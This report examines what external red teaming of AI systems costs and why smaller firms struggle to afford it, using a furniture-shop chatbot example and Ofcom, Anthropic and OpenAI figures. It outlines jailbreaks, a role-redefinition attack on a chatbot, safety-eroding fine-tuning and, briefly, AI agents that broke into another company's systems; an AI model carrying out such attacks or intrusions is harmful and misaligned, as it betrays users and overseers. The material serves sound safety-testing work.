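# The cost of external red teaming for AI and what smaller organisations can afford

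## What external red teaming is and who uses it

External red teaming is adversarial testing of an AI system by people who do not work for its developer, usually by arrangement with the developer. The testers try to make the system misbehave, such as by getting it to explain how to build a weapon or hand over another user's data, and report how they did it so that the developer can fix the fault. The name comes from American military war games, in which "blue teams" fought enemy "red teams". Cybersecurity borrowed it for exercises in which hired hackers try to break into a network, and AI developers took it from there. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, considers the practice relatively mature in cybersecurity but much less clearly defined in AI, where it is unclear what counts as "breaking" a model.

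Official definitions differ on who the testers are. *Artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in collaboration with its developers. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reserves the term for third-party evaluation, which would mean that a company's own staff cannot red team. In practice, the term is used more loosely. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, found that most red teaming was done by model developers, by deployers (companies that build a product or service on a model) or by evaluators these firms had hired.

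*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, divides evaluation into first-party (in-house), second-party (contracted) and third-party (independent). Most of what AI companies call external red teaming is second-party, because the developer picks the outsiders, decides what they may see and normally pays them. Under the terms described in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, OpenAI reviews their publications before release, and no payment depends on the result.

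OpenAI has also narrowed what it means by "red teaming". Its *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) applied the term to any structured use of people or AI to explore a new system's risks. A year later the company kept the term for attacks on specific safeguards, and used "subject-matter expert probing" for sessions in which, for example, biologists judge how much a model could help a novice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the term broadly, defining a red team as a group that searches for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. A small company is most likely to encounter this broader sense.

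### People, software and benchmark tests

In manual red teaming, people write the prompts, enter them and read the replies. If a prompt that begins "tell me a story about" gets past the safeguards, they can try more prompts like it. In automated red teaming, software, usually another AI model, writes the attacks and often scores the replies as well. In mixed campaigns, people write a first batch of attacks and a model generates more from them. OpenAI uses all three approaches. Research has shifted heavily towards automation. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated and 38 manual, though a count of publications is a poor guide to what companies do in private.

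Unlike red teaming, a benchmark puts the same predetermined questions to every model and scores the answers automatically, so that anyone can rank the models. One early safety benchmark, from the industry group MLCommons, had more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. Red teamers fit their attacks to one system and change them as they learn, so their results are rarely comparable, even between two campaigns inside one company. Automation has made the distinction less clear, since a program that runs thousands of stored attacks against a model is much like a benchmark. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses the confusion between the two more fully.

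Both methods struggle with rare failures. If a chatbot does something harmful in one conversation out of a thousand, a run of 1,000 independent test conversations would miss the fault about 37% of the time, and the tester would need roughly 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives a formal version of this limit and checks eight evaluation suites against it. The suites were adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. A skilled red teamer improves the odds by looking where faults are likely, but if a campaign finds nothing, other testers, or the same ones with more time or access, might still find faults.

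### A campaign from start to finish

OpenAI uses the word "campaign" for one red teaming effort with a set scope, aimed at a particular model or system. An online furniture shop with twenty employees might want a customer-service chatbot. The bot would run on a large developer's model, read the shop's delivery and returns policies, look up orders and issue small refunds.

The furniture shop first chooses which risks to examine, and red teamers call the result a threat model. As CSET uses the term, it describes the system, what could go wrong with it and in what circumstances, including who is using it. The shop's list might include a fraudster who talks the bot into refunding a sofa that arrived in perfect condition, or a stranger who gets it to reveal a customer's address. It should also include people who mean no harm, such as a customer who asks about a cracked table, gets a confident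 but false account of consumer law and acts on it. Bioweapons would come near the bottom, because the bot adds little to what the same model already offers elsewhere. Past incidents and old customer complaints are cheap sources for the list.

The next step is to recruit testers. Ofcom distinguishes generalists such as software testers, technical specialists who can automate parts of the work, and domain experts hired for their knowledge of a field. The shop might want a security tester, someone who knows consumer law, and native speakers of its customers' languages. Firms can easily underestimate the need for native speakers. When the safety company ActiveFence tested several language models in seven languages, its testers probed for Bengali hate speech with phrases that Bangladeshi nationalists use against Hindus. A prompt translated from English would probably not have included those phrases.

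The shop must also decide which version the testers see. OpenAI points out that testing an early model without safeguards shows what the model can do but leaves the planned safeguards untested. The shop's supplier will probably not offer a model without safeguards, but the shop can build a private copy of the whole chatbot, with invented orders and the same permissions as the real one. If the testers get only a chat window, they can't find out whether the refund function can be abused.

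Testers need instructions and an interface. The instructions describe the system and its safeguards, set priorities and explain how to record a finding. The interface can be the ordinary chat window, which is realistic, or a programming interface, which lets testers send attacks in bulk. The wording of the instructions can affect how many attacks succeed. Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions from organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, and rewrote them for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. They then used an AI attacker to run 22,500 attacks on five models, varying only the instructions and the target. Attacks succeeded more often with very general or very specific descriptions of the risk than with descriptions in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm,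 and less often when they included explicit definitions of it.

That last result seems to conflict with Ofcom's advice to begin by defining the harm clearly. The two may be compatible, because whoever grades the replies needs a definition even if the attacker does better without one. The attackers in the experiment were AI models, and human testers may respond differently. Still, rewriting a page of instructions costs a small firm almost nothing. The shop could ask its testers both to try whatever they like and to obtain a refund on one particular order, and leave out the vaguer request to "test the refund function".

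Someone has to grade the findings as they come in. The usual summary is an attack success rate, which at this stage means the share of all attack prompts that produced the harm in question. A safe-or-unsafe verdict can hide the difference between a proper refusal and a reply in which the model failed to understand the prompt. ActiveFence has used a five-point scale that separates the two, since a more capable version of the model might understand and comply. Some findings fall under no existing rule. If the bot promises free delivery to Orkney, the shop has to decide whether that is a safety failure, a commercial problem or good service, and then write a rule for it. The shop can also save the best prompts and rerun them on the next version of the bot.

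The last stage is acting on the results, and campaigns often go wrong here. The shop might add a filter, move the refund decision to ordinary software that checks the order record, or postpone the launch. Experts told Ofcom that some firms skip this stage in their hurry to release. *Organization Matters* (2025), which used interviews to study red teaming inside organisations, found a related habit of treating red teaming as "the last pass" before launch, when there is little time left to change the design. Ofcom recommends a new assessment after every major change to the system, which makes red teaming a recurring expense.

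### Which purposes need outsiders

OpenAI gives four purposes for external red teaming: finding new risks, stress-testing safeguards, adding domain expertise and providing independent assessment. Some of these depend on outsiders much more than others, so a company with little money has good reason to consider them separately.

An organisation cannot do an independent assessment in-house, whatever its budget. Independent assessment is valuable because the people making the judgement have no stake in the launch. This matters a great deal for a laboratory whose models might help with weapons or cyberattacks. For the furniture shop, it matters mainly if a large customer, an insurer or a regulator asks for it.

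A firm needs outside domain experts only where it lacks the expertise itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, considers outside assessors especially helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where the developer may have neither the data nor the experts. A small company often knows its own trade better than any tester it could hire. A shop's returns clerk, for example, knows the usual refund tricks but is unlikely to know how a suicidal customer might write to a chatbot or how the bot should respond.

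Insiders share assumptions about how people will use a product, so outsiders can find risks that they miss. Red teaming of OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, revealed that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered. A small firm can get part of this benefit from employees who didn't help build the system, though a team of twenty has few such employees.

Companies need outsiders least for stress-testing safeguards, at least when they already know which failure they fear. Staff and software can try thousands of variations on a forbidden request, and the work doesn't always require AI skills. When Snap, the company behind Snapchat, paid outside hackers to attack its image features, a member of its safety team was surprised that many of them knew little about AI and got round the filters through creativity and persistence. But some attacks take more expertise. The UK institute's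 red teamers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that produced forbidden cybersecurity help across all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how they wrote custom software to carry the jailbreak from one step of a task to the next. Few small companies employ anyone who could do that.

### Who uses it, and OpenAI's admission

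The regular users of external red teaming are large AI companies. OpenAI brought in outside experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2 in early 2022 and has used outside experts since. Microsoft runs an External Red Team Alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts. Siva Kumar (2026) presented it in July in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have ongoing relationships with outside evaluators, Google DeepMind also uses them but discloses less, and Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent.

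The largest AI companies' arrangements with outside organisations now go well beyond red teaming. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will study models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their roles. Critics think the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. This kind of access takes staff time on both sides, and a company of twenty people could not host it.

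OpenAI wrote a white paper on its external red teaming in November 2024 and posted it to the preprint server arXiv in January 2025. In the paper, it lists as a limitation that this form of red teaming takes a lot of time and money, and that organisations with fewer resources may be unable to use it effectively at scale. OpenAI left this limitation out of the shorter web summary it published with the paper.

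The wording concerns only red teaming done at scale with recruited experts, special access and written reports. Four months earlier, Ofcom thought that most firms that build or deploy generative AI, even small ones, should be able to run a useful version within their budget. Ofcom counts one person looking at a handful of harms as red teaming. Both statements can be true, and the practical question is how much less protection the one-person version gives than OpenAI's.

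Money can be a barrier even for specialists. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss, it retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve. The company asked outside assessors to review that work rather than repeat it, because the experiments needed infrastructure and skills that are uncommon outside the major laboratories.

### Three kinds of smaller organisation

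In this report, a "smaller organisation" is a developer or deployer without a permanent red team. How much it must test depends mostly on how much of the system it built.

A small developer that trains its own model has the most testing to do, because no upstream developer has tested the model. It has to find out what the model can do without safeguards, then whether the safeguards work, and it has to guess how customers will use the model. It may also find few examples to follow, because it is most likely to train a specialised model, and CSET observes that discussions of red teaming tend to leave out specialised models, such as those for scientific research.

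A developer that adapts an open model, usually by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples), can easily undo the original developer's safety work. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples severely damaged a model's safety. A filter for toxic text does not help, because the examples contain nothing toxic. The choice of examples also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) points to earlier work in which researchers weakened a model's safety by fine-tuning it on harmless examples picked for their resemblance to harmful ones in the model's internal representations. The original developer's red-teaming report therefore no longer fully describes the adapted model, and the adapter has to repeat at least the tests of refusals after each round of training. Many developers are in this position.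 *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 tagged derivatives of just four small base models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

The furniture shop belongs to the last group, the deployers that use another company's model through a programming interface. It cannot alter the model and does not need to repeat the supplier's tests for bioweapons. It has to test what it added: its instructions to the model, the documents the bot reads, the tools it can use and the permissions behind them. Casey reports in *You can't firewall a conversation* that an attacker's message redefined the role of Lenovo's chatbot, and the systems behind it carried out the bot's requests without checking whether the user was allowed to make them. Casey works for a company that sells AI security, but missing permission checks are a familiar problem in software, and testing the model alone would not have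 exposed this one.

Deployers can rely on some of their supplier's testing if the supplier publishes enough of it. OpenAI now recommends that outside evaluators state which model, tools and safeguards they tested and how much effort they put in. A deployer can compare that description with its own product. If the two differ, or the supplier has published nothing, the deployer has to do the testing itself.

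## What a human red-teaming campaign costs

Companies publish little about what red teaming costs. In 2024 Ofcom found that no firm disclosed the full operating cost of a red-teaming exercise. Several had released partial details, such as the number of testers or an hourly rate. These details support rough estimates if it is clear which part of the cost each one covers.

### The parts of the bill

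A campaign's cost is the sum of five parts:

> Cost = preparation + (testers × hours × hourly pay) + analysis and reporting + model access and computing + care for testers

Preparation is all the work done before the first attack, such as choosing the risks, recruiting testers, writing their instructions and building a safe copy of the system. The organisation that commissions the campaign usually pays for this, mostly in staff time. Ofcom expects the staff to come from engineering, legal, programme management and trust and safety (the department that deals with abuse of a service). Some firms also pay for outside research into the harm. The furniture shop, for example, might ask a suicide-prevention charity how people in crisis write to strangers. Some campaigns also need a lawyer. Ofcom warned in 2024 that a British firm would risk prosecution if it directly tested whether its model could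 produce sexual images of children.

Tester pay is the number of testers multiplied by the hours each works and their hourly rate. Three outside testers who each work 20 hours at $100 an hour cost $6,000. This is the easiest part of the cost to calculate, so it is easily mistaken for the total. The developer or deployer that hires the testers normally pays them. OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors compensation as direct payment, credits for using its models, or both. Some assessors decline the money on principle, and their own funders pay for the work instead. Assessors who receive only credits also need other funding for salaries, because the credits only cover use of the model.

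Analysis and reporting involve reading the replies, deciding which are failures, looking for patterns and writing up the findings. An outside firm may include a report in its fee, but someone at the company that hired it still has to read the report, reproduce the findings and decide what to do about them.

Model access and computing costs are the supplier's charge for each test message or, for a developer that runs its own model, the cost of the hardware. They tend to be small in a manual campaign because people type slowly, but can grow very large when software writes the attacks. Care for testers covers the organisation's measures to protect people who spend their days reading disturbing material.

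The formula leaves out the cost of fixing faults, which depends on what the testers find. It does include the cost of testing the fixes, and each round of testing adds hours and analysis.

### Ofcom's estimate for one harm

The most detailed public cost breakdown is an estimate by the regulator Ofcom for a hypothetical large social media service, used mainly by children, that wants to add a chatbot producing text and images. The service has never done any red teaming. It decides to test for one harm, eating-disorder content, and brings in an outside expert on the subject to work with its own employees.

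In Ofcom's story, the team first agrees on what counts as eating-disorder content, looks at past cases on the service and asks the model's developer about known weaknesses. It then invents users to impersonate, including a child who comes across the material by accident when asking about exercise or celebrities, and someone with an eating disorder who searches for the material with code words. The team writes a first set of prompts by hand, and a language model produces variations to bring the total to 10,000. Classifiers, programs that sort content into categories, pick out the chatbot's harmful replies. The team finds that the chatbot does worse with images than with text and is especially weak against prompts that ask it to play a role.

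Ofcom estimated that the work would take 143 person-days from a team of 12: one AI specialist, one specialist in the harm and ten technologists. The totals by role and the rounded shares in this table are calculated from Ofcom's figures.

| Phase | AI specialist (days) | Harm specialist (days) | Technologists (person-days) | All (person-days) | Share of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling the team | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 7% |
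| Objectives and scope | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 8% |
| Scenarios | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 15% |
| Running the tests | 5 | 0 | 50 | 55 | 38% |
| Analysis | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 21% |
| Report | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 10% |
| Total | 38 | 33 | 72 | 143 | 100% |

Running the tests takes 38% of the team's time. The team spends 43 person-days before the first attack and 45 after the last one, so a budget that covers only the testing sessions leaves out about three-fifths of the work.

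Nine of the ten technologists work for only one week, running the tests. The other three people do 98 of the 143 person-days. Using five technologists in the test week instead of ten would therefore cut the total by only about a sixth. If the phases follow one another, the AI specialist is busy for 38 working days, or nearly eight weeks. That is within the range Google gave Ofcom for its own red-teaming exercises, which typically last between six weeks and three months.

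If the outside expert is the harm specialist, as the story suggests, outsiders do 33 person-days of work, or 23% of the total, and the service's own employees do the rest.

Ofcom gave no wages, so estimating the cost requires a rate from another source. At eight hours a day, 143 person-days is 1,144 hours. At $100 an hour, roughly what OpenAI reportedly paid the experts who tested GPT-4, the exercise would cost about $114,000. At $20 an hour, the top rate Anthropic paid online workers for attacking its models in 2022, it would cost about $23,000. Both rates are fees for testers and exclude the taxes, benefits and equipment that an employer also pays for its own staff. The higher figure is more realistic, because few AI specialists work for $20 an hour. A company that knows its own average day rate can get a better estimate by multiplying it by 143.

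Ofcom left computing out of its estimate, reasoning that most services already have machines they can use for a few weeks. It estimated that the exercise would need at least four Nvidia A100 chips, which data centres use to run large models, and acknowledged that smaller companies without them might pay more. A model too big for one computer could raise the computing cost tenfold or more. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the filters that the fictional service adds afterwards, and any money the service loses by holding back the chatbot until the filters work.

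Ofcom expects a second exercise to be cheaper, for instance when the service tests the same chatbot for another harm, because the team and its tools already exist. The new harm would still need its own expert, definition and invented users. Ofcom presented its figures as an indication of magnitude and asked companies whether they matched real exercises. The figures are most useful for comparing the phases, because the proportions between them are less likely than the total to change with the size of the company.

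### Campaigns from 2022 and 2023

The best-known figures from real campaigns are several years old. According to Ofcom, OpenAI invited 50 domain experts to test GPT-4, and each spent 10 to 40 hours on it over the six months before its release in 2023. Ofcom, citing press coverage, says they were "apparently" paid about $100 an hour. Multiplying these numbers gives 500 to 2,000 hours of testing and $50,000 to $200,000 in fees.

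Those sums cover only tester pay. If testing made up the same 38% of the work as in Ofcom's estimate, and everyone's time cost the same, the whole GPT-4 campaign would have cost between $130,000 and $520,000. This is a guess, because Ofcom's estimate is for a fictional company, but Anthropic's figures suggest that the gap between tester pay and total cost can be even wider.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic recruited 324 online workers in the United States to attack its models between November 2021 and June 2022. It found 307 of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through the freelance site Upwork. The workers made 38,961 attacks, each a short conversation in which they tried to make an AI assistant say something harmful. At each turn they saw two possible replies and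 chose the worse one, which gave them two chances to catch a bad answer.

Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations. They could finish at least two sets of five an hour, which comes to at least $15 to $19 an hour. Upwork freelancers earned $20 an hour. At the Mechanical Turk rate, all the attacks would have cost between $58,000 and $74,000, or less than two dollars each. Anthropic reports spending at least $60,000 on the workers.

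Ganguli and colleagues added that full-time engineering, together with training and running the models, raised the cost by at least an order of magnitude. That puts the total at $600,000 or more, with the workers' pay making up at most about a tenth. Most companies would not face the same ratio, because part of Anthropic's money went on building the 12 versions of its models that it was studying, in three sizes and with four levels of safety measures. A deployer that tests one finished chatbot has no models to train, but it still needs someone to build the testing interface, manage the workers and analyse thousands of conversations.

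Low pay also created work later on. About 50 of the workers produced some 80% of the attacks, and a few found that they could earn more by reusing a template. One template asked for an insulting term for a given group that began with a given letter, and a worker could keep changing the group and the letter. Such attacks add to the count, but the developer learns little from them. Other workers asked the model how to make a bomb or methamphetamine. A worker on $15 an hour can obtain such an answer, but grading it takes an expert, and Anthropic could not be sure that its workers knew enough chemistry to do so.

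Grading was difficult even without specialist questions. Ganguli and colleagues gave 1,000 of the conversations to reviewers, three per conversation, to rate how successful the attack was. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Across the three reviewers and the original attacker, kappa was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when the only choices were success and failure. With agreement that low, one person's rating is weak evidence, and each additional rating costs money.

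Meta's campaign for Llama 2, an open model it released in 2023, used more people. Ofcom reports 350 red teamers, including outside experts, contract workers and an internal team of about 20. It doesn't give their hours or pay, so the campaign's cost can't be calculated from the headcount. If each person had worked for just one day, the total would be almost two and a half times the person-days in Ofcom's estimate.

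### What recent disclosures add

OpenAI has more recently disclosed more about access and dates than about money. One of the few headcounts is for the testing of ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI reportedly gave 16 researchers with doctorates 40 hours to attack it. If that means 40 hours each, the campaign took 640 hours and would have cost $64,000 in fees at the GPT-4 rate, well within the range for GPT-4.

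OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert red teaming to develop a universal jailbreak for the model's cybersecurity safeguards. At $100 an hour, that time would cost $600, not including the experts' training, preparation or reporting. The institute is a government body with specialists on its permanent staff. A small company that hired a good security tester for six hours might get a similar result or find nothing.

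The same case shows why a budget needs to cover a second round of testing. OpenAI changed its safeguards after the institute reported the jailbreak, but the institute couldn't check whether the final set-up worked because the version OpenAI then supplied had a configuration error. OpenAI reports that the final configuration blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its separate campaigns with outside red teamers. It doesn't disclose how many people worked on those campaigns, for how long or for what fee.

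In another assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, spent a week (2 to 9 April 2026) testing two early versions with the biological content filters switched off. It ran its existing tests of biological knowledge and held open-ended conversations with the model, but did not systematically test how well the safeguards resisted jailbreaks. A full campaign would probably cost more than this week of work, because SecureBio had already written its tests and still had time for only part of what a full campaign would cover.

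The campaign for OpenAI's next model lasted longer. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes more than a month of testing by four private red-teaming organisations, starting on 3 June 2026. OpenAI built them a special connection to the model that showed them the safety monitor's reasoning about their attacks and the classifiers' labels for them, neither of which a real attacker would see. Such access takes the developer engineering time to build, but it lets testers spend their paid hours on likely weak points rather than guesswork.

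OpenAI's account of this testing gives no headcount, hours or fees, and the duration alone is a poor guide to cost. Two hypothetical cases both fit the published facts. If each organisation had one person on the job for 20 working days, the campaign would have taken 80 person-days and cost $64,000 at $800 a day, the GPT-4 rate for eight hours. With five people each, it would have taken 400 person-days and cost $320,000.

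OpenAI says it saves money by working with the same organisations over many launches, because the testers know its rules and safeguards and can build on earlier attacks. Ofcom estimated that assembling a team and agreeing on its objectives took 22 person-days, and a returning team would skip much of that work. A company that runs one campaign every two years, with new testers each time, pays for this setup every time.

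The UK institute also tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round up to the launch, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but the institute still expects further testing to find similar ones. Testing a model this complex has no natural end, so testers stop when the time or money runs out. A campaign's price therefore means little without a statement of how hard the testers tried.

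Preparation can be a large expense. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-day workshop where 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders helped work out how a future, more capable model might contribute to a biological attack. The workshop alone took 50 person-days, none of them spent on red teaming, which is more than a third of Ofcom's total for a complete exercise. The furniture shop faces more familiar risks and can agree on a list of them in an afternoon.

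### What raises the price

Expertise has the most visible effect on cost. GPT-4's experts reportedly earned $100 an hour, five to seven times what Anthropic's online workers earned. A company can limit the extra cost by having generalists look for failures and an expert grade only the replies that need one. This works less well when the attack itself requires specialist knowledge, such as the code words that people with eating disorders use.

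Audio and video take longer to check than text, because a reviewer can skim a page in seconds but has to listen to a recording or watch a clip, often paying attention to both pictures and sound. A thousand three-minute recordings take 50 hours to play once. Ofcom notes that reviewers also miss more harmful content in audio and video, so a company may need to have some of it checked twice. Testers also need a more elaborate set of attacks if users can upload their own pictures or recordings.

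Long conversations also multiply the hours. In Anthropic's study a conversation usually had one to four turns, and the pay rates imply that it took six minutes at most. At that pace a 20-turn conversation would take about half an hour. An expert on $100 an hour would cost $10 for each short attempt and $50 for each long one, and most attempts fail. A red-teaming expert told Ofcom that malicious users may spend hours trying to wear down a model's safeguards, and that testers often cannot afford to do the same.

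Whether to pay for testing long conversations depends on who uses the product. Another of Ofcom's experts said that firms are less likely to fix a fault that appears only after more than 20 exchanges, because ordinary users seldom go on for so long. That is reasonable for a chatbot that handles a shop's delivery enquiries, but much less so for one that lonely people talk to every evening. The shop could also take the cheaper option of ending each chat after 15 messages and handing the customer to a person.

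Agents, AI systems that use tools and take actions, raise both preparation and testing costs. OpenAI argues that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of turns, so one bad reply proves little. Testers must check whether an attack keeps working throughout a long task, which requires a realistic test environment. The UK institute built a simulated company network where an attack takes 32 steps, and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

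The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens for each of those attempts. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and suppliers usually charge by the million. For each dollar charged per million tokens, an attempt that used its full allowance would cost $100, and ten would cost $1,000. The exercise measured what the model could do rather than how well its safeguards held, but a human red teamer who directs an agent through a task of this length would incur the same kind of cost.

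OpenAI keeps this cost down by testing in two stages. It first checks whether a jailbreak produces forbidden answers to several sample requests, and tries it on long tasks only if it does. The furniture shop can do the same on a much smaller scale. Its testers can first look for messages that get the bot to agree to a bogus refund, which takes minutes, and then run only those messages in the private copy of the shop's systems to see whether any money moves. The second stage takes longer because someone has to inspect the order records after each attempt and reset them before the next.

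### Fatigue and care for testers

The formula multiplies testers by hours, so it treats one person working for 80 hours the same as four people working for 20 hours each. In practice the two differ. One person Ofcom interviewed said that red teamers often reach their limit after about 20 hours of reviewing content. This is one practitioner's impression, not a measurement, and the limit probably varies with the material, but planners can use it as a rough guide.

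If the fictional service had no classifiers, people would have to read all 10,000 replies, which would take 167 hours at one minute each. With a limit of 20 hours a person, the service would need nine reviewers, or 17 if it wanted two opinions on every reply. The hourly pay is the same as for a smaller group working longer, but the service has to recruit and train more people, and a larger group will disagree about more cases. Classifiers reduce the reading, but they also make mistakes. One developer told Ofcom that its software had flagged pictures of belly buttons as sexual content.

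Tired reviewers miss things, and disturbing material can harm them. Before Anthropic's study began, Ganguli and colleagues interviewed people who had managed similar work at large technology companies. They took several precautions as a result, some of which cost money. They added a preview to the reviewing software so that workers could skip conversations they didn't want to read. They limited the reviewing to a small group from Upwork, who shared a chat channel with the researchers. They also paid reviewers by the hour, because quotas add to the stress, so Anthropic paid for the extra time when someone worked slowly or took a break.

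Survey responses suggested that the reviewers were coping well, with average ratings of 0.31 for feeling upset and 0.24 for feeling afraid on a scale from 0 to 4. The 49 responses came from only 15 people, who answered voluntarily and had been free to skip anything they did not want to read. The result is encouraging for work organised in that way, but it is weak evidence about testers assigned to produce the worst material a model can generate.

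Other precautions are cheaper. Snap and HackerOne, which ran its image tests, blurred explicit pictures until a tester chose to reveal them. Ofcom's fictional service gives its team safety training at the start and has software check the replies first, but the estimate has no separate line for care, so the time presumably comes out of the other phases. How much a real company has to spend depends on the harm it is testing for. Testers who spend a week trying to get refunds from the furniture shop's bot won't need counselling. But if the shop also wants to know how the bot responds to a suicidal customer, someone has to write those messages and read the replies, and the shop should allow for shorter shifts and a second person to share the work.

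## Why smaller organisations struggle to run it at scale

Before testing a refund bot, a small furniture shop and a retailer with 20,000 employees would both need a definition of a fraudulent refund, a list of tricks to try, a safe copy of the system and someone to judge the results. The cost of a campaign depends much more on the risks it covers than on the size of the company, so a small company has to spend a far larger share of its money and time on one.

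### A third of the year for five harms

Ofcom estimated that a first exercise on one harm would take 143 person-days. A firm of ten people who each work 220 days a year has 2,200 person-days, so one exercise would use 6.5% of them. For a company of 1,000 people, the share is 0.065%. The ten-person firm also couldn't staff the exercise as Ofcom imagined it, because the estimate assumed a team of 12.

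The gap in cost per user is similar. At $100 an hour, the exercise costs about $114,000. That is a tenth of a cent per user for a service with 100 million users, and $5.70 for a firm with 20,000.

Most products can cause more than one kind of harm. Suppose the ten-person firm makes a wellbeing app for teenagers and wants to test its chatbot for five kinds of harmful content: eating disorders, self-harm, suicide, pornography and false medical advice. At 143 person-days each, the five exercises would take 715 person-days, or about a third of the firm's working year. The table shows how that total changes under other assumptions. All the figures are calculated from Ofcom's estimate.

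| Assumption for five harms | Person-days | Share of the firm's year |
|---|---|---|
| Every exercise costs the full 143 | 715 | 33% |
| The last four skip assembling a team | 675 | 31% |
| The last four cost half as much | 429 | 20% |
| Full cost, plus a second language | 1,245 | 57% |

For one language, 715 person-days is an upper estimate. Ofcom expects repeat exercises to cost less but doesn't say how much less, so the 50% discount in the table is only an illustration. Ofcom had a large social media service in mind, so a small firm could write fewer than 10,000 prompts. If the firm hired outsiders to do the harm specialist's share, its own staff would still have 550 person-days of work, a quarter of their working year.

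The last row is based on the assumption that adding a second language means repeating the scenarios, the tests and the analysis, but not the planning or the report. Machine translation would make this cheaper, but it would miss the local phrases that native speakers know. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) cites research showing that most testing covers only English. A small firm with customers in three countries may well also test only in English to save money.

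New releases add to the work because testing has to be repeated. Ofcom advises firms to test before and after they add safeguards, and again after launch. A deployer doesn't fully control this timetable, because its supplier may replace the underlying model on its own schedule. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that changes to a model or the software around it can make an assessment misleading within days or weeks. Large companies face the same problem, but they have permanent teams to deal with it.

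Small developers that train general-purpose models have the most harms to test for, since they have to guess what all their customers will do. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) suggests at least 12 areas to test, including privacy, law, medicine, election campaigns and chemical weapons. At Ofcom's rate, 12 exercises would take 1,716 person-days, or 78% of the ten-person firm's working year. A developer of a narrow model, such as one that only transcribes speech, could skip most of these areas.

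A small firm can reasonably argue that it needs less testing because a fault in its product can hurt fewer people. Ofcom partly agrees, saying that models with more features and more users warrant a bigger red team. But having fewer users does not make the harm to each person less serious, for example when a teenager gets dangerous dieting advice.

### Obstacles that money does not remove

A grant or an investor could pay for 715 person-days, but the firm would still have to find people with the right skills. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a shortage of talent for the most demanding assessments, which require expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. A single organisation often lacks some of this expertise, so the paper recommends forming consortia and training academic researchers to join them.

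Even the richest developers get little of these assessors' time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early cases in which outsiders worked inside a developer. The evaluation group METR had one person at Anthropic for three weeks. Later, METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its AI agents had broken into another company's systems. The incident was so large that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A small firm wouldn't need investigations nearly this deep, but one developing a capable model may want some of the same people. Demand is also likely to grow, since the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "adequately qualified" external evaluators.

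Some assessors may turn down work, especially on the riskiest systems, for fear of being sued. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that assessors usually have far less capital than the developers they assess, and that a developer might sue them over a finding that hurt its sales. A small developer can also have trouble finding assessors, because larger companies sometimes publish outside test results without naming the testers.

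The shortage matters much less to the furniture shop, which needs a security tester and someone who knows consumer law, both long-established professions. Finding testers is much harder for a small developer whose model can design proteins, because they must understand both the biology and the model.

Testers also need someone inside the company to work with. OpenAI's internal teams usually make the first decisions about what to test, because they know how the company built the model and what earlier tests found. They then write the testers' instructions. At a ten-person firm, the only person who can do both jobs may be the engineer who is trying to finish the product.

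The same engineer will probably have to sort the findings. If testers send the furniture shop 60 reports, and each takes an hour to reproduce and discuss, the engineer will spend seven or eight working days on them before fixing anything. The shop can pay a consultant to remove duplicates and rank the reports by severity. But a consultant can't decide whether the bot should offer a refund when a customer says a sofa "feels wrong", because that depends on how generous the shop wants to be.

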